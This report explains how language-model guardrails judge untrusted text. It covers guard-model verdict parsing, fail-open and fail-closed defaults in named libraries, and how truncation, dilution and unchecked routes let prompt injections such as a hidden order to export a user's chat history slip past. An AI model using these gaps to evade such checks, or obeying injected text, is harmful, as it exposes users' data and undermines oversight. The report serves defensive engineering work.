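# Language models as safety gates for untrusted text: unreadable verdicts, shortened inputs and what gets missed

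## How a language-model gate reaches a decision

Software built on language models takes in a lot of unvetted text, such as user messages, emails, web pages and the output of other programs. Many developers check this text before it reaches the main model or a person. A program asks a language model whether the text is safe, then blocks it or lets it through depending on the answer. Researchers and vendors call such checks guardrails, safeguards or moderation filters. In this report, the whole check is the *gate*, the model inside it is the *guard model*, and the decision that the program extracts from the model's reply is the *verdict*, usually safe or unsafe.

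"Unsafe" covers both harmful content, such as a request for help with building a bomb, and prompt injection, meaning text with instructions intended to take over the model that processes it. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), the paper on an open-source guardrail system that Meta runs in production, gives an example of prompt injection. An AI agent planning a beach holiday opens a travel review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside address. A guard model scans the page first. If it flags the page, the program drops the page from the agent's context, and the agent plans the holiday without it.

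### From text to action

Suppose the web page arrives at a gate. The program first measures the page's length in tokens. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, from the language model's fixed vocabulary. In English, a token averages roughly three quarters of a word. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once. The instructions, the text and, if the model writes its answer, the answer must all fit inside it. Prompt Guard 2, a small detector from Meta, has a context window of 512 tokens, while many general models can take whole books.

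If the page is too long, or longer than the developer wants to pay for, the program can drop part of the text, which is called *truncation*, or split the text into consecutive pieces called *windows*, which the guard model judges one at a time. This meaning of "window" is different from the one in "context window".

Next, the program inserts the remaining text into a prompt. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's first guard model of that name, lists four parts of the prompt: guidelines that define each category of violation, the type of classification (a user's message or an assistant's response), the conversation itself, and the output format. The template for Llama Guard 4 in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still has all four. It opens with the task, lists the unsafe categories, puts the conversation between two marker lines, and ends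 by requiring the first line of the reply to read "safe" or "unsafe".

The inserted text may contain something that looks like an instruction, so prompt writers sometimes add a warning. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, includes a policy under which the guard model must only classify the message and never follow instructions inside it.

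The program then calls the guard model and gets a reply. Most guard models reply in text, which the program has to turn into a verdict, a step called parsing. After that, the program passes the page on, drops it, halts the agent or queues the case for a human reviewer.

### Three kinds of guard model

The simplest guard model to set up is a general one with a written policy in its prompt. An example in Anthropic's developer documentation gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a message and a list of unsafe categories, and asks for nothing except an object in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. For the holiday page, a reply in that format could look like this:

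```
{"violation": true,
 "categories": ["prompt injection"],
 "explanation": "Hidden order to export the chat history."}
```

The prompt also tells the model to leave out markdown formatting and code fences, which chat models often put around code and which would cause a strict JSON parser to fail. The program caps the reply at 200 tokens.

Llama Guard belongs to a second family, generative models that their developers trained for moderation. It writes text too, but very little of it. A safe input gets the single word "safe". An unsafe one gets two lines:

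```
unsafe
S1,S2
```

The codes stand for categories, here violent and non-violent crimes.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a hybrid. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight reasoning models with extra training for labelling content under whatever policy the developer supplies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the online-safety organisation ROOST, puts the policy in the system message (the slot for the developer's instructions) and the text to be judged in the user message. The reply has two channels, one for the model's reasoning and one for the final answer, and the developer chooses the form of the answer. It can be a single character, 0 or 1, or a JSON object:

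```
{"violation": 1, "policy_category": "H2.f"}
```

A longer variant adds rule numbers, a confidence level and a short rationale. The guide advises developers to state the exact format near the top of the policy and repeat it near the bottom, which suggests that the model does not always follow it. It also recommends a generous output limit, or ideally none, because the model's reasoning uses tokens before the answer begins. A cap of 200 tokens would be harmless for a model that answers immediately, but it could cut this one off before it reaches a verdict.

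Prompt Guard 2 represents the third kind, a small encoder, which is a model that reads a text and returns numbers instead of writing a continuation. The larger version has 86 million parameters, against 12 billion for Llama Guard 4, and it needs no prompt template: the program feeds it the bare text. As the sample code in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* shows, the model computes two numbers (logits), one for "benign" and one for "malicious", and the program picks the class with the higher one. A standard formula turns the pair into a probability:

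$$p_{\text{malicious}} = \frac{e^{z_m}}{e^{z_b}+e^{z_m}}$$

where $z_b$ and $z_m$ are the two logits. In the examples in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the text "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a text that opens with an order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000.

Barring a numerical fault, the encoder's score cannot be malformed, because its last layer has exactly two outputs and any two finite numbers give a $p$ between 0 and 1. The program can always compare $p$ with a threshold and get an answer, though the answer may be wrong. The call may still fail because a server is down.

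A generative model is not guaranteed to return a valid verdict. It writes its reply one token at a time from a vocabulary of many thousands, so it can produce a vast number of different replies, and only a handful of them are valid verdicts. Training makes the valid ones very likely but doesn't rule out the rest. The model therefore sometimes produces an *unreadable reply*, one from which the program cannot extract an allowed verdict, such as broken JSON, an empty string, a refusal to discuss the topic, or a sentence that stops half-way.

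Longer replies presumably offer more opportunities for this, and they also take more time. In *RealGuard*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured about 3 output tokens and 29 milliseconds per decision for Llama Guard 3-8B, compared with about 285 tokens and 792 milliseconds for GuardReasoner-8B, a guard model that writes its reasons before its label.

Structured Outputs, which gpt-oss-safeguard supports, narrows the gap by holding a reply to a fixed JSON schema, although a reply that hits its length cap still ends early. Llama Guard offers a neater solution because "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in its vocabulary. A program can ignore the written reply and read the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first token, which makes a generative guard model behave like a scorer. The model description in Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* recommends this method for obtaining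 scores, with a threshold for the final decision. The method requires access to token probabilities, and it does not carry over directly to a model that reasons first, because that model's first token is not a verdict.

Some programs don't take that route even where they could. Mozilla.ai's library any-guardrail puts many guard models behind one interface, which includes a field for a score. For *Prompt Guard 2*, the library fills this field with the probability that the input is malicious. For *Llama Guard* and *gpt-oss-safeguard*, it leaves the field empty and takes the verdict from the generated text.

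### Measuring a gate

A gate can err in two directions, and one small table is enough to define both rates. Imagine 1,000 texts, 100 of them unsafe:

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe texts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe texts | 90 | 810 | 900 |

*Unsafe recall* is the share of unsafe texts that the gate blocks, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe texts that it blocks, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Some authors instead report the share of safe texts that get through, here 90%, and call it specificity or safe recall. Both rates describe the gate as a whole, so a text that the program blocks because it could not read the reply still counts as blocked.

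Many papers summarize a gate's performance with one number, the F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of blocked texts that were unsafe. In the table, precision is 80 out of 170, or 47%, and F1 is 59%. F1 has a drawback, because it changes with the mix of safe and unsafe texts. If the same gate were given 500 unsafe and 500 safe texts, with both error rates unchanged, F1 would rise to 84%.

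If a guard model returns a score, the developer can move the threshold to miss fewer attacks but flag more benign prompts, or the reverse. Meta compares such models by their recall at a 1% false positive rate, which Chennabasappa and colleagues describe as the share of attacks a model detects when its threshold is set to flag only 1% of benign prompts.

Current guard models perform unevenly even on short text, where length causes no trouble. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 configurations. Its shortest inputs run to 256 words, each made from a labelled sample padded with neutral Wikipedia text. ShieldGemma-9B had the lowest recall, catching 41.5% of unsafe texts with 4.3% false alarms. PolyGuard-7B had the highest recall, 91.9%, but also the worst false-alarm rate, 32.8%. Llama Guard 4 caught 55.5% of unsafe texts with 7.4% false alarms, and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard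 caught 83.7% with 18.9%. The plain average over all 15 is about 73% recall and 13% false alarms, so a typical guard model misses roughly one in four short unsafe texts on this test.

Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, one of the models in that comparison, has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. When the evaluators counted "controversial" as unsafe, recall was 87.9% and the false-alarm rate was 15.3%. When they counted it as safe, recall fell to 56.5% and the false-alarm rate to 3.6%. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the rule that turns its label into a verdict.

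Liu and colleagues compared an overlapping set of models on established safety benchmarks and also found that the Llama Guard models scored lower. On user requests, Llama Guard 3-8B reached an F1 of 68.8% and Llama Guard 4 reached 65.5%. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B reached 83.7% under the lenient reading of "controversial" and 76.5% under the strict one.

Meta reports the most impressive figure, 97.5% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, but it measured this on a private English test of a narrow task. In Mozilla.ai's tests, Prompt Guard 2 caught 97% of the attacks in one public collection but scored an F1 of 24% on another. Meta limits the model to detecting explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, which probably explains much of the difference.

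### A reference gate

The pseudocode below combines the steps for a generative guard model. `POLICY` is a written policy, and `FORMAT` is an instruction to reply with only `{"verdict": "safe"}` or `{"verdict": "unsafe"}`.

```
 1  KEEP = 2000
 2
 3  function gate(text):
 4      tokens = tokenize(text)
 5      if count(tokens) > 2 * KEEP:
 6          tokens = first KEEP of tokens + last KEEP of tokens
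 7      prompt = POLICY + FORMAT + detokenize(tokens)
 8      reply = call_guard_model(prompt)    # "" if the call fails
 9      try:
10          verdict = parse_json(reply)["verdict"]
11      on any error:
12          return "unsafe"
13      if verdict is neither "safe" nor "unsafe":
14          return "unsafe"
15      return verdict
```

The gate sends texts of up to 4,000 tokens to the guard model whole. For longer texts, it sends only the first 2,000 and last 2,000 tokens, a form of truncation known as *head-and-tail sampling*. Line 10 fails if the model's reply is empty, a refusal in plain prose, JSON that breaks off early or an object without a verdict field. Line 13 catches valid JSON with an unusable verdict, such as "probably safe".

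In most runs the guard model settles the matter and line 15 hands on its verdict. At two places the program does.

The first is lines 5 and 6. If the holiday page is 10,000 tokens long and the hidden order sits in the middle, line 6 deletes the order from the text the guard model reads. Even a perfect guard model would then correctly judge the remaining 4,000 tokens to be safe, and the gate would pass the full page with the order still in it.

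The second is lines 11 to 14, where the program supplies its own verdict after the guard model has replied or failed to reply. The reference gate is *fail-closed*: it treats a text as unsafe when the check produces no verdict, so a harmless page can be blocked because the reply is missing a bracket. A *fail-open* gate lets the text through instead. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) documents this behavior in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, whose optional policy check returns "allow" when the reply is empty or does not parse. Changing one word in line 12 and the same word in line 14 would make the reference gate fail-open.

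## What published gates do when the verdict cannot be read

The Gemini CLI gate is one of 496 call sites that Shihao Weng, Longtian Wang and colleagues examined in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*. A call site here is a place in code where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. The sites come from 40 popular open-source agent systems totalling 13.4 million lines of code, including the coding agents Codex and OpenHands.

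Most of the sites are not safety gates. Often the model chooses the agent's next tool or summarizes a conversation. A label or score from the model steers the program at only 50 sites, in 17 systems, and these include both safety verdicts and other judgments, such as whether a step succeeded. The study is therefore mainly evidence of how developers handle model replies in general.

A study like this has to find missing checks, which leave no trace in the code, and someone who reads the code first tends to overlook the same checks it omits. Weng and colleagues therefore split the work among language-model agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and controlled what each could see. One agent read a call site and described what the call had to achieve, in terms that would stay true if a developer replaced the prompt, the parser and the fallback. A second agent saw only that description and listed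 the checks the call needs, including a check only if it could name a concrete failure that would happen without it. A third agent listed the checks in the code without seeing the second agent's list, and a final agent compared the two lists.

Three authors reviewed the agents' output, in full for most steps and by random sample for the two largest, and made 17,428 judgments in all. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ran from 0.91 to 0.99, so gross errors by the agents are unlikely. The list of needed checks still reflects judgment, and the authors concede that other analysts might have drawn up a slightly different list.

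The systems do well on the usual audit question of whether a call has any checks around it, since 82% of sites have checks in code both before and after the call. But of the 492 sites with a list of needed checks, only 26 (5.3%) satisfy the whole list, and the median site satisfies a third of it.

The 5.3% makes the code look worse than it is, because one incomplete check disqualifies a site. The share of needed checks that the code fully satisfies is more informative. It is 37% across all sites and 28% for checks on the reply. If a site needed four checks and met each independently with a probability of 37%, it would meet all four about 2% of the time.

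Much of the code that runs after a model call is meant to keep the program running. The paper counts 557 checks that extract or clean up the usable part of a reply and 479 that catch errors or retry, compared with 114 that check a value against an allowed set or range. A gate needs the last kind most because its verdict must be one of two or three words.

Fail-open handling is one of the paper's ten categories of gaps. In these cases, a program that should reject an invalid reply instead substitutes a default or passes the failure on as a normal result. The paper reports 146 such gaps at 128 sites in 30 of the 40 systems.

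That is not a count of safety gates that let unsafe text through. One of the examples is JARVIS, an assistant that hands tasks to other AI models. If a reply lacks the word "yes", the program makes no tool call. This may be the wrong default for the user, but it lets no unsafe text through.

Manual review also found a complete path from a bad reply to a harmful effect at runtime for 23 of the 146 fail-open gaps. Enforcing the missing check would have narrowed that path in one of the 23 cases and closed it in none. On this evidence, fail-open handling is widespread but seldom the weak point in an attack.

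However, the screening excluded defects that appear only in a non-default configuration, and defects in parsing or retry code shared by all of a system's outputs. The Gemini CLI gate is optional, so the screening presumably excluded it.

### Two gates, line by line

STORM is a research program that writes Wikipedia-style articles on a topic the user enters. Before it starts, it asks a model whether the topic is appropriate. The prompt requests "Yes." for an acceptable topic, and "No." with the number of the violated rule for any other. In outline, the gate works like this:

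```
1  try:
2      reply = first item of call_model(prompt)
3      if reply starts with "No":
4          return a rejection message
5  on any error:
6      return "Sorry, the input is inappropriate."
7  return "Approved"
```

Only line 3 tests the reply, and it checks whether the reply begins with "No". If the model writes "no" in lower case, the test fails and line 7 approves the topic. The same happens if the model declines to discuss the topic ("I can't help with that"), explains itself before saying "No", or returns an empty string. The test can also wrongly reject a topic, because "None of the rules applies" begins with "No".

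Lines 5 and 6 block the topic if the request raises an exception. So STORM's gate is fail-closed for exceptions and fail-open for unreadable replies, and nothing in the code suggests that anyone chose this combination. When the reply is empty, the topic passes if the client returns a list containing an empty string. If the client returns an empty list, taking the first item raises an exception and the gate blocks the topic. Approving only replies that start with "Yes" would remove most of these differences.

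Gemini CLI's gate judges actions instead of topics. Before the agent uses a tool, for example to run a shell command, the gate can ask a model whether the call complies with a security policy. The model must answer allow, deny or ask the user. Weng and colleagues describe these steps:

```
1  policy = the tool's policy, or an empty one
2  reply = call_model(policy, tool_call)
3  if the request fails:      return ALLOW
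4  if reply is empty:         return ALLOW
5  if reply does not parse:   return ALLOW
6  return the verdict in reply
```

When a tool has no policy, line 1 supplies an empty one, so the model has no rule to judge the call against. Lines 3 to 5 turn three different failures into approval. The paper reports six return paths in the full code, five of which allow the call, and only a reply that parses can lead to a denial.

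The developers wrote two later guards that fail closed when a checker throws an exception. These guards never act on a failure of this gate, because the gate converts the failure into an ALLOW, indistinguishable from a real one, before they run. Removing that conversion would be enough for the guards to catch the failure. The gate also has a third verdict, asking the user, which suits an unreadable reply quite well.

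Gemini CLI has a rule-based alternative with the same three outcomes. Its *Policy engine* gives the example of a rule that lets shell commands beginning with `git status` run. Matching a prefix doesn't require a model, so there is no reply to misread, but such rules can cover only what their author thought of.

### What guardrail libraries do by default

Many developers don't write this code themselves. They take a library, and with it the library's handling of failures.

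NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails fails closed in at least one parser. It supports a guard model, Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, which can reason before it labels a prompt and a response as "harmful" or "unharmful". The toolkit removes the reasoning, and the function that extracts the label returns "harmful" if parsing fails, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*. If the model call itself fails, the toolkit by default catches the exception and returns the message "Internal server error", as NVIDIA documents separately.

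Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail supports the same model and also blocks text when it can't find the verdict. According to *Nemotron Content Safety*, the library marks the text as not valid and adds a flag, `parse_failure`. The flag distinguishes failed parses from real findings of harm, whereas NVIDIA's function returns the same word for both. An operator can use the flag to count unreadable replies or to send those texts to a second check.

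The library applies the same rule to WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI that can judge a user's request and an assistant's response in one reply. One verdict can therefore be readable while the other is missing. According to *WildGuard*, the library blocks if the verdict on the request is missing. When it is also judging a response, it blocks if it can't parse the verdict on the response, even if the request was judged safe.

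NeMo Guardrails also has a simpler parser, `is_content_safe`, which searches the reply for keywords. "Safe" or "no" means that the content is safe, and "unsafe" or "yes" means that it is not. These rules can produce a verdict when the model gave none. Taken literally, they classify the content as safe if the model replies "I can't tell whether this is safe" or "No, I can't help with that". STORM's gate would treat the second reply as a rejection.

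NVIDIA warns developers who write custom prompts to adapt the keyword logic. One of the toolkit's own tasks, a fact check, uses "yes" for acceptable content, so the program inverts the parser's result. If a parser returns "unsafe" for replies it can't read, a task that inverts the result will approve those replies.

OpenAI Guardrails, a library that wraps OpenAI's client and runs checks around each model call, fails open by default. If a check fails to execute, the library reports that the check found nothing, and the program continues. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "Fail-Safe Mode". Developers who want the program to stop must set `raise_guardrail_errors=True`, which OpenAI calls "Fail-Secure Mode".

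OpenAI's example of an execution failure is an invalid model name. A developer who mistypes the guard model's name would therefore get a gate that fails on every text and lets every text through. The result object has one field for a failed execution and another for the original exception, both separate from the field that reports a violation. The program has to check those fields, though, and the sample code in the *Quickstart* handles only violations. OpenAI's guide also doesn't specify whether a reply that arrives but doesn't parse counts as an execution failure, so the setting may not cover unreadable replies.

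Mend's guardrails library has the same flag with the same default. Mend's *error handling* justifies the default on the grounds that an execution error is not a safety violation. That is true, but a program can still withhold text that nobody has checked. Mend tells developers to inspect the results if their application needs to react to errors.

LlamaFirewall is Meta's guardrail system, and its handling of unreadable verdicts is harder to establish. The system can ask a language model whether an agent has drifted from its task. In Meta's *alignment check scanner tutorial*, the model returns an observation, a thought and a true-or-false conclusion. When the conclusion is false, the scan returns ALLOW with a score of 0 and the reason "default". The Prompt Guard scanner returns the same result for a benign message in Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*. Both examples show scans that worked, so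 they don't settle what happens when the model's reply is broken. If a failed scan returned the same three values, no later program could distinguish it from a scan of clean text.

Two products that sit between applications and models now block by default. One is LiteLLM, a library that gives many model providers one interface and can send text to a security service from Palo Alto Networks. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* lists a setting for when that service is unavailable, which can be "block", the default, or "allow". Configuration errors block traffic under either setting, so the mistyped name that switches off an OpenAI check would stop traffic here.

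AISIX, a gateway from the company API7, runs built-in checks and can call outside moderation services or a developer's own scripts. Before version 0.11.0, its `fail_open` setting defaulted to true, so a text went through unchecked when the service behind a check did not answer. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* reports that the default is now false. The change affects configuration files that omit the setting, so an upgrade alone can turn a fail-open gate into a fail-closed one.

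### Different failures under one setting

The cases so far involve several kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies, although a setting such as `fail_open` suggests that a check either works or fails.

A person can often still read the verdict in a *malformed reply*. A user of the agent framework CrewAI posted an example in *CrewAI Guardrails output issue*. The guard model had returned an object with `"valid": true`, as the framework required, but more text followed the closing bracket and the strict parser rejected the whole reply. Blocking here would be a false alarm caused by formatting. A more tolerant parser or a second attempt might recover the verdict.

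An *empty reply* contains no verdict to recover. It can occur when a reasoning model uses up its output limit before it reaches the answer, or when a provider's content filter returns a successful response with no message in it. If the program tries to read the text of the missing message, it raises an exception.

A *refusal* is well-formed prose but not a verdict. It may still carry information, since a model is presumably more likely to refuse when the text is harmful. If so, the texts that a gate passes after a refusal are more likely than usual to be unsafe.

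A *timeout* usually results from the state of the service or the length of the text. LiteLLM has a separate timeout setting, which defaults to 10 seconds for the Palo Alto Networks service. A second attempt may succeed if the service was only busy.

An *exception* can come from any of these, or from a program fault unrelated to the text. Such faults tend to persist. An invalid model name, for example, makes every check fail until someone corrects it. A fail-closed gate then blocks everything, which users notice within minutes, while a fail-open gate lets all text through unchecked and the system appears to work.

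The four gates whose handling is clearest treat these failures as follows. The entries for empty replies and refusals in the two right-hand columns follow from the parsing rules, since neither kind of reply contains the label the parser requires.

| Failure | STORM | Gemini CLI | NeMo Guardrails (Nemotron) | any-guardrail (Nemotron, WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed reply | Passes unless it starts with "No" | Passes | Blocks | Blocks and sets flag |
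| Empty string | Passes | Passes | Blocks | Blocks and sets flag |
| Refusal in prose | Passes unless it starts with "No" | Passes | Blocks | Blocks and sets flag |
| Timeout or other failed request | Blocks if it raises an exception | Passes | Returns an error message | Not specified |

AISIX uses one setting, `fail_open`, for several kinds of failure. It applies when an outside service is unreachable, slow or overloaded, or rejects the call. It also applies when a developer's script crashes or returns a verdict the gateway can't read, and when the gateway can't decode the text well enough to show it to a check. A developer who sets `fail_open` to true because a moderation service is sometimes slow therefore also accepts text that no check could read.

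Some cases override the setting. If the gateway is holding back a streamed response and finds nothing it can scan, it refuses the response even when the setting is true. In monitor mode, where checks only record what they would have done, traffic proceeds when a service is unreachable, even when the setting is false.

API7's gateway records why a check failed. If it lets the text through, it stores a tag such as `lakera_timeout` or `bedrock_5xx`, which names the service and the problem. If it blocks the text, it puts the tag in the error message and in a metrics label, so an operator can tell an outage from a run of unsafe texts. It records only the first such failure in each request.

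Records like these can show how many replies fail. Source code shows only which branch a failed reply takes, though often with complete certainty. Suppose two installations of a fail-open gate run identical code, but the guard model gives an unreadable reply once in 100,000 texts in the first and once in 20 in the second. The second passes 5% of all texts without a verdict.

Weng and colleagues note that their runtime tests show that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens in use. For each suspected weakness that depended on a model's reply, they tried up to ten ways of provoking the bad reply and stopped when one worked. They used a single substitute model in place of each system's own. Measuring the frequency requires logs or experiments that count unreadable replies, and whether failing closed is worth its drawbacks depends on that frequency.

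### Routes on which nobody calls the gate

All these settings take effect only after a check has started or tried to start. If a text takes a route that never calls the gate, no check fails, so a fail-closed setting does nothing.

The AISIX gateway checks text that a program sends to a model provider in a chat message, but not text uploaded as a file. API7 states that this holds whatever the value of `fail_open`. The usage record for an upload has empty guardrail fields and no warning. The gateway does check the requests that set up batch jobs and the responses to those requests, but by then the uploaded file has already gone to the provider unchecked.

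Text can also go unchecked because of how a gateway is configured. In AISIX, each check applies only where an operator has attached it, for instance to a model, a team or an access key. Deleting a team also removes the attachment, and a check with no attachments left inspects nothing, though the gateway logs one warning. If an operator attaches a check to a model and later places that model in a group, the check still covers requests addressed to the model but not those addressed to the group, even when the gateway passes them to the same model.

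Some products skip the gate on purpose. Google Cloud's model-based policy check for its customer-service agents ignores short utterances by default, though developers can enable it for all utterances. The default presumably saves time and money on greetings and one-word answers, but an attack such as "ignore all previous instructions" can also be short.

In other programs, the gate depends on an argument that a developer can leave empty. Oscar, a set of tools from the Go project, has a function that builds a model client with a safety checker attached. If the caller passes `nil` (Go's empty value) as the checker, the function returns the same client as the version of the function without checks.

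Text reaches an agent by several routes, and not every check covers all of them. When a developer uses OpenAI Guardrails with an agent, the library runs its prompt-injection check before and after each tool call. It runs the other checks, including the one for jailbreaks, only on the agent's input and final output. The travel page from the earlier example would arrive as the result of a tool call, so only the injection check would cover it. If that check failed to execute, the default setting would let the page reach the agent unchecked.

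The policy engine in Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, produced a readable verdict and denied a click in every run of a test by Weng and colleagues. However, the code that carries out clicks never read the decision.

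## What published gates do with text that is too long

A gate can return a readable verdict without checking most of a long text, because the program often passes only part of the text to the guard model.

### Why gates shorten text

A guard model cannot read more text at once than fits in its context window. Prompt Guard 2's window holds 512 tokens, or about 380 English words, so the 10,000-token holiday page is roughly twenty times too long. BERT, the 2018 Google encoder whose design Prompt Guard 2 follows, has the same limit. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) attributes BERT's limit to memory. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

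Many general models could take that page whole, and for them the reasons to shorten it are delay and cost. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* gives timings for the injection detector in LLM Guard, the security company's open-source library of text checks. With an optimized runtime, the detector takes on average 104 milliseconds to check a short input on an ordinary cloud processor and 8 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Checking the holiday page's 20 windows of 512 tokens one after another would take at least two seconds on the ordinary processor, or 0.15 seconds on the graphics processor.

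Hosted services charge by length. Microsoft bills for its injection detector, Prompt Shields, per 1,000-character text record, rounding up for each request. The sample configuration in LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* uses a price of 38 cents per 1,000 records. At about four characters per token, the holiday page has 40,000 characters and costs about 1.5 cents to check. Sending only its first and last 2,000 tokens costs 0.6 cents. That saves about 0.9 cents per page, or about $9,100 a day for a service that checks a million such pages daily.

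### Where head-and-tail sampling comes from

Head-and-tail sampling has worked well in document classification. Chi Sun, Xipeng Qiu and colleagues tested it in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019). BERT reserves two of its 512 positions for special markers. They compared filling the remaining 510 with the first 510 tokens of the text, the last 510, or the first 128 plus the last 382.

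On IMDb film reviews, which the classifier labeled positive or negative, the error rate was 5.42% with both ends of the text, 5.44% with only the end and 5.63% with only the beginning. The test set has 25,000 reviews, so keeping both ends instead of only the end meant about five fewer errors. Most of the reviews were short enough to fit whole, which shrinks any difference between the methods. On Chinese news articles, which the classifier sorted by subject, the error rate was 2.43% with both ends, 2.58% with only the beginning and 3.17% with only the end. It makes sense that the end was more useful for reviews and the beginning for news, since reviewers tend to finish with their opinion and news stories announce their subject at the top. Keeping both ends also beat methods that encoded the whole text in pieces and merged the results.

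The best choice varies with the task. *Transformer and Hybrid Deep Learning Based Models for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2024) tried the same strategies for telling machine-written text from human writing and got the best results using only the beginning of the text. *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (2022) describes truncation as "often effective" but notes that the key information may lie outside the first 512 tokens.

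For a gate, the trouble lies in what the label means. Suppose a text consists of $n$ passages. Let $s_i$ measure how positive passage $i$ of a review is, and let $u_i$ be 1 if passage $i$ of a web page is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Roughly,

$$\text{opinion} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \text{unsafe} = \max_{i}\, u_i$$

An enthusiastic reviewer is enthusiastic in most passages, so deleting the middle of the review barely moves the average. A page with one hidden order has a single passage with $u_i = 1$, and deleting that passage drops the maximum to 0. (The formula is a simplification, because some texts are unsafe only when read as a whole.)

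Sun and colleagues also trained their classifier on texts shortened the same way as the test texts, so it could learn to classify a text from its beginning and end. Most guard models have presumably had no such training. An attacker can also choose to put an instruction in the middle of a text, where a reviewer has no reason to hide an opinion.

Ranking sentences to decide which to keep doesn't necessarily help. *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* describes a method that keeps the first 512 tokens and adds up to 512 more from the sentences ranked highest by TextRank, an algorithm that favors sentences resembling many others in the document. An order to export a chat history resembles nothing else on a travel page, so TextRank would probably place it near the bottom. The paper also tests adding random sentences instead, which would give the order some chance of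 being selected.

### What tools offer instead

*Text Guide* (2021), a paper on classifying long texts, describes truncation as losing information but requiring minimal computation. LLM Guard first used truncation, then moved to methods that require more computation. According to Protect AI's *Changelog*, version 0.3.1 (November 2023) cut long prompts to the model's maximum length. By early 2024, version 0.3.7 could score each sentence separately, which the developers expected to be more accurate but slower. Version 0.3.12 (April 2024) added more "match types", the library's term for ways of presenting text to the detector.

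The scanner's documentation uses the type `FULL` in its example and says switching types might improve accuracy on longer prompts. It doesn't list the other types, so a developer has to read the source code to learn which ones drop text. In September 2025, the latest release was 0.3.16, from May of that year, and the changelog's entry for the next version was empty.

Scoring sentences separately prevents a short instruction from getting lost among harmless sentences. But the detector then scores each sentence without its neighbors, so an instruction spread over two sentences may look harmless in both. Splitting can also interfere with tools that edit text. In October 2023, LLM Guard's developers removed splitting from the scanner that hides personal details because it was breaking the redaction.

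Some gates scan long text in windows, a compromise between scanning the whole text and scanning single sentences. For Prompt Guard 2, Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel to detect violations anywhere in the prompt. The networking company F5 uses this method in an injection detector for its AI gateway, but labels the detector experimental and warns against using it in production. In F5's *Prompt Guard*, windows can hold 32 to 512 tokens, with a default of 512, and each window overlaps the next by half.

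With these defaults, every passage of up to 256 tokens appears in full in at least one window. But the overlap nearly doubles the work, so the holiday page would need 39 windows instead of 20. F5 adds that smaller windows can be faster but may miss context.

API7's AISIX gateway also splits long text when it uses Microsoft's moderation service. According to API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the gateway sends at most 10,000 characters per call and checks every chunk, without truncating the text. The developer's time limit applies to each call rather than the whole check, so with the three-second limit in API7's example, four chunks could take up to 12 seconds if the gateway sends them one after another.

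A gate can also refuse overlong text. LLM Guard has a scanner that enforces a maximum token count, according to AppSecSanta's *LLM Guard*. LiteLLM blocks attachments that are too large for Google's checking service, Model Armor. In the example from LiteLLM's *Model Armor*, it blocks a file of 5,242,880 bytes and returns an error with the file's size and the limit, 4,194,304 bytes. A separate setting lets through attachments that arrive only as links, but it doesn't cover oversized files.

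A gate that rejects text for being too long is failing closed. It never passes text after reading only part of it, but users with long, harmless documents have to split them or use another service.

### A complaint about long text

In *Long text is systematically not detected*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user gabrieleai reported that long text "systematically fails to be detected" by Protect AI's injection detector. The user claimed that the detector would miss an injection added to the end of almost any Wikipedia article. The example was several paragraphs about Wikimedia Commons followed by an order to ignore the previous instructions and return some code.

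A maintainer replied that one reason was the context length of BERT models. The developers planned to try longer windows, but the maintainer thought it was better to handle the problem when running the model, with "different truncation techniques". The reply linked to LLM Guard's scanner code.

The length limit plausibly explains the misses on whole Wikipedia articles, but probably not the one in the posted example. That text has about 285 words, or roughly 380 tokens by the usual rule of thumb. It should fit within the 512-token limit, in which case the detector received the instruction and still missed it.

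A likelier cause is *dilution*, in which a detector misses a short unsafe passage because it makes up a small share of the text being judged. Here the order was about 5% of the words. A simple test would be to move the order to the front, where truncation that keeps the beginning can't remove it. If the detector still missed it, truncation would not be the cause.

The two causes need different fixes. If the program had cut off the end of the text, keeping both ends would have restored the order. If the cause was dilution, keeping both ends would not help with a text that already fits, but scoring each sentence separately might.

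### Limits in hosted services

Developers who use a hosted service are bound by its length limits, and the three services below respond differently to longer text.

| Service | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters for the prompt, 10,000 for up to five documents together | Error |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 25 text units per second (about 25,000 characters) by default in AWS's early guide; 200 in two US regions from February 2025 | Throttling error |
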